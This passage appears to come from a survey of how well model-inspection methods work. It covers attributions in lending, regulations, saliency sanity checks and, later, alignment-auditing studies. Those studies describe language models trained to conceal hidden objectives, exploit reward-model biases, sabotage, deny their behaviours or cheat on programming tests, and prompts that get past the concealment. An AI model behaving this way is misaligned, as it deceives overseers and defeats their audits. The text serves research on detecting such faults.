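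For a refused applicant from group B, an inspector could include the group in the Shapley calculation as a variable that the model ignores. If the inspector draws hidden values independently of the known ones, living outside the district gets −0.5 and the group gets 0. If the draws are conditional on the known values, the district gets −0.35 and the group −0.15. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* says that a high score for a protected characteristic such as race indicates that it plays a substantial role in the decision. This doesn't follow with conditional draws, because the −0.15 belongs to a variable that the model never receives. With independent draws, the zero is correct for the model but doesn't rule out its use of a proxy. Logical reasons don't rule this out either, since the only sufficient reason for the refusal is that the applicant lives outside the district.

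The −0.15 doesn't prove that the district is a proxy either. It would be the same if the model used people's record of repaying earlier loans and that record differed between the groups in the same proportions.

To find out why the district predicts repayment, the lender has to look within each group. Suppose it approves applicants whose chance of repaying is above 75%, and consider two possibilities:

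| | Lives in the district | Lives elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Repayment depends on the district** | | |
| Group A | 90% | 60% |
| Group B | 90% | 60% |
| Everyone | 90% | 60% |
| **Repayment depends on the group** | | |
| Group A | 90% | 90% |
| Group B | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone | 84% | 66% |

A model given only the district learns the same rule whether repayment depends on the district or on the group, and every influence score is the same. When repayment depends on the group, the district is useful only because it indicates an applicant's group. The lender can discover this only with data on the groups, which many lenders avoid collecting. Even when repayment depends on the district, it is still a normative question whether a lender should refuse someone because of how their neighbours repay.

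### Legal duties to give reasons

In the United States, Regulation B requires a creditor that refuses credit to state its specific principal reasons, or to tell applicants that they may ask for them. Its official commentary accepts several ways of choosing reasons from a credit scoring system. One picks the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants. Another uses the average for applicants who only just passed. Both are attributions with a baseline, and for a scorecard that adds up points, the first gives the same result as Shapley values with independent draws.

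Suppose the lender with the guarantor rule refuses someone who has a job but neither a guarantor nor collateral. If each variable is present for half of applicants, the Shapley values are +5/24 for the job and −7/24 for each missing item. A notice based on these values would accurately list "no guarantor" and "no collateral", but the applicant might well think they needed both, when either would have been enough. The commentary doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Regulation B's notice therefore has to give explanatory reasons but not a justification. Amendments that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 would keep this duty but remove liability under the regulation for neutral criteria with unequal effects, such as the district rule.

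In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check (C-203/22). The court held that EU data protection law entitles such a person to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have led to a different result. For the refused applicant, this means saying that either a guarantor or collateral would have led to approval, which follows from the necessary reasons for the refusal.

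Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers high-risk systems, including most credit scoring, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as its starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define such systems, to December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring, which would leave the right with little to apply to until then. The article doesn't specify whether a ranking of variables by influence would be enough of an explanation.

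## Does inspection find faults that are known to be there?

The lender's model is simple enough to calculate what an inspection method should report. For a network that classifies X-rays or writes text, researchers usually don't know the right answer in advance. Instead, they destroy what a network has learned and check whether its explanation changes, or they train a fault into a model and check whether an inspector finds it.

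### Randomising a network

A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that mattered to a classification. If it describes the network, it should at least change when random numbers replace the network's weights. To test this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomised several image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also shuffled the labels of the training images, trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels, and compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

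The gradient passed these tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were randomized. The maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector does without using a model.

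Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, a bird was still recognisable in the maps, but the signs of the scores no longer agreed with those in the original maps. The lender's model shows why. For an applicant with an income of 2 and spending of 0, gradient × input gives spending a score of 0 and income a score of twice its weight. Income therefore ranks first for any weight other than zero, and only the sign and size of its score depend on what the model learned. In pictures of handwritten digits, the background is zero, so the digit stands out in the same way.

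Later work made the verdict on guided backpropagation less clear. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task. It used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. When an image contains only one object, a good map and a useless one may both highlight it.

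*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the gradients unmodified produce different maps when a network's weights are randomised. One explanation it suggests is that a randomised network is less smooth, which makes its gradients noisier. A map could therefore change even if it described the trained network poorly. Passing this test is also weak evidence that a method describes the network well, because a program that used the weights to generate random scores would pass too.

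### Planted cues

A stricter test is whether an explanation exposes a particular fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted false cues in training images. Each cue gave away the label but had nothing to do with the task. The cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. The tag, for instance, appeared on every hand X-ray from one age group. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to images from other classes switched more than 85% of its predictions to the cue's class, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every cue.

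The researchers then compared saliency maps of images containing the tag with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Their similarity score is 1 for identical pictures and far below 0.1 for two random ones.

| Method | Hand X-rays: faulty network | Hand X-rays: normal network | Dogs: faulty network | Dogs: normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
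| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag both when the network relied on it and when the network ignored it. For the dogs, the gradient's map of the normal network was even closer to the ideal. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores for the faulty networks but also gave the strongest false alarms on the X-rays and the dogs. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

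An inspector who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. On hand X-rays without a tag, the maps of faulty and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for every method except guided backpropagation. The researchers conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the fault. Their own scale rates this similarity as weak, so the maps did differ, but the conclusion is reasonable. A changed map doesn't point to a tag that isn't in the image, and an inspector with only one network has no normal network's map to compare it with.

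Two other kinds of explanation also depended on knowing what to look for. TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. They ranked more images with the cue near the top for a faulty network when the researchers chose a test image containing the cue.

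The same study asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Among those who had not heard about possible false cues, the median rating of the faulty network was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. A 3 shows some hesitation but not rejection. With influence functions, people gave the normal network a 3 as well. The faulty network's median fell to 2 only among people who knew about the cues and saw TCAV's results.

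*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It also relies on comparing explanations of faulty and normal models. A measurable difference shows that an explanation contains information about the cue, but someone who has only the faulty model might still not notice the cue.

### Do explanations help people find mistakes?

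Data scientists are the most likely users of inspection tools, and they often miss faults in plain view. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 of them a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, trained on US census data from 1994. Six used the plotted curves of an additive model and five used SHAP on boosted trees. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise:

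| Problem | Number who identified it |
|---|---|
| The average age, 38, replaces the true age of 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 may not suit a model for use today | 10 of 11 |
| Federal employees appear under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns record the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours are grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
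| Only 20 misclassified people are available as a guide to improving the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants didn't need a plot to find the problem that nearly everyone identified, because they were asked directly whether a model from 1994 would work on current data. The duplicated names and columns are faults in the data, so someone who examined the columns before training could have found them. The study had no group without a tool, so it can't show whether the tools helped, only that having one wasn't enough.

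In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Participants leaned towards using the model even when they had noticed something suspicious, and even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations so that they made no sense. More experienced participants leaned less towards using it.

Complicated plots may have caused these misreadings, but a simple model can also distract people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. Some saw its coefficients and others only its predictions. The model used either two variables or eight, but its predictions for the apartments shown were the same in every group, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

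In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients of the two-variable model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they didn't follow its advice more closely, even when doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high. People who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who couldn't.

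The explanation was accurate, since the coefficients described the model exactly. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had kept people from noticing the odd apartments. In a later experiment, they added a message pointing out which apartments were unusual, and the difference between people who saw the coefficients and people who didn't essentially disappeared. People also corrected more mistakes when they made their own estimate before seeing the model's. The most useful help was therefore a warning that a record was unusual, which an inspector can get by checking how far the record lies from the rest of the data.

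Results for explanations of image classifiers have been similarly disappointing. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), 150 online workers tried to guess which wrong labels a classifier had chosen. Showing them visual explanations reduced the average accuracy of their guesses by roughly 10%. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) used images of artificial animals whose colour influenced the classifier. Two advanced explanation methods did not help people find the biases significantly more than a simple display based on the model's outputs. However, one of the two, which shows how an image would have to change to alter the classifier's output, was more helpful for the strongest bias.

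### The auditing game

An inspector can question a language model directly, so they have to decide whether examining its internals or its training data is worth the extra effort. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) on the model that recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup. They had trained it to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so.

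Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective. The result is good evidence that more access helps, but it doesn't show how much the weights and the data each contributed, because the same teams had both. Four teams are also too few to rule out a difference in skill.

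In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and examined its conversation and internals separately. They trained it first on invented documents about 52 biases, then to exploit those biases, and finally to resist questioning.

Two ways to get around the model's concealment are to have it write the user's next message and to have it complete a text about "the assistant" in the third person. In the original game's model, the first revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. In the replication, both worked before the last stage of training but almost never afterwards.

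Inspecting the model's internals revealed more. One feature was active on the invented documents and whenever the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. But the researchers already knew about the biases, and in the original Llama the feature had responded mainly to chemistry and technology. They acknowledge that the feature might not have led a team without that knowledge to the objective.

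### Conversation against internals

Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore turned to AI agents as investigators. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The three saboteurs had not been trained to conceal anything, so they were easier to catch than the model in the game.

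The largest comparison of tools is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours and to deny it. The behaviours include flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about its trained behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

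| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation alone | 35.5% |
| Conversation and many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation and many generated prompts for the model to write a user's message | 53.2% |
| Conversation and many answers whose opening words are already written | 51.6% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful sets in the table need no access to the internals. When the agent had to write its own prompts for these techniques, it did no better than with conversation alone, so the improvement came from having another model generate many varied prompts.

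Tools that read or changed activations helped with only some models. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the other half from example conversations. With the weaker of two kinds of concealment training, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models but made almost no difference on the others. With the stronger kind, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points on both groups.

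Access to relevant evidence also didn't guarantee that the agent would use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. In another case, features related to AI regulation led the agent to the right topic, and it identified the model's hostility to regulation in eight of 16 runs instead of one. Such results depend on the investigator's skill as well as the tool.

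### A known rule

*AuditBench* checks only whether someone can name a behaviour. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internals help to recover the exact rule it follows. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten variables, such as the price and colour of a car. Each copy followed a random decision tree that used one to four of them. Some copies also learned to explain their decisions correctly, some to give a false explanation based on other variables, and the rest learned no explanation.

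An agent saw ten decisions by a copy, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions. Guessing would be right about half of the time. The average accuracies were as follows:

| What the agent saw besides ten decisions | No explanation learned | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
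| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best if it had learned to answer truthfully and was harmful if it had not. Gradients and a related method, relevance patching, helped in all three cases. Sparse features and circuit tracing did not reliably help in any of them, although circuit tracing had produced the convincing route from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

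Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason in the scores that the tools gave each variable. Once the variable's identity and value were accounted for, whether it belonged to the rule explained a further 56% of the variation in its scores with relevance patching, 19% with the gradient, and at most about 2% with the readouts based on activations or sparse features. Several of those readouts mostly reflected which variable they were reading. They showed what information was present in the network, whether or not it affected the decision.

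The benefit of gradients was also modest. A simple program that was given the same ten decisions and assumed the rule was a decision tree reached 77.1% without an explanation and 78.5% with a false one, close to relevance patching. Knowing what kind of rule to expect therefore helped almost as much as access to the internals. Internals are most useful when queries are scarce. The advantage of relevance patching was largest, at about ten percentage points, when the agent was shown only three decisions, and it shrank as more were shown.

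In an earlier study by a different team, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model with a calculation tool audited simulated networks equally well whether it could read their weights or only query them. For models of this size, an inspector with unlimited queries may have little need for the weights.

Neither *AuditBench* nor *Pando* lets the agent search the training data. The evidence on whether searching it helps comes mainly from the game with four teams, where it can't be separated from the evidence for internals. The results with influence functions suggest one limitation, since the functions pointed to the planted images only when the researchers already had a suitable example.

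### Are planted faults too easy to find?

All of these tests assume that planted faults resemble natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It compared 33 models trained on a narrow topic with the models they came from. The differences in activations revealed the topic even when the models were processing unrelated text. Ordinary training uses much more varied data and would probably leave weaker traces.

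In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of planting a fault affects its detection. They used seven training methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the quirk from the models' internals. One detection tool was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

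The oracle led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate fell to 10.8% when the researchers put the quirk into a model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. It was 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating the answers of another model that had it. A tool can therefore score well or badly on the same quirk depending on how researchers trained it into the models, even when the models show it equally often.

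The earlier study of narrow training recommended mixing in unrelated data to make such tests more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues tried this in eight comparisons with the oracle. Detection became clearly harder in two and easier in two, and stayed about the same in four. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends judging a planted-fault model by several measures of realism. These measures correlate with how easy the model is to audit, but the paper does not show that realism causes the difference. Developers could also end up optimising the measures instead of realism.

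Another approach is to test tools on faults that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched ordinary conversations for surprising behaviour and then edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of results from a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's two inputs were called "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made this mistake once in 30 attempts.

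They then asked an agent to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. The agent could read the conversation, and in some tests could also use an activation oracle, sparse features or written descriptions of activations. None of these tools improved its predictions, although all three kinds had helped in earlier tests with planted faults. The result was the same across two target models and agents from three companies.

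Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk often shows up as a concept that is missing from the prompt, such as a secret word, so an inspector can look for whatever doesn't belong. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt already. In cases like this one, the tools picked up the names "max" and "min" as well as the mistaken range, but they almost never connected the names to the range. The activation descriptions contained an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

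The agent was not allowed to steer the model or alter its activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The study is therefore evidence against reading activations, but it did not test intervening on them. Faults can also be deliberate, and an owner who wants to hide one can make a model's explanations misleading.

Anyone who could edit the prompt and rerun the model could have answered the agent's questions without any tool. Developers most need internal tools for questions they can't check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic has used internal tools for such questions when assessing its own models, but there are no known answers against which to measure how often the tools are right.
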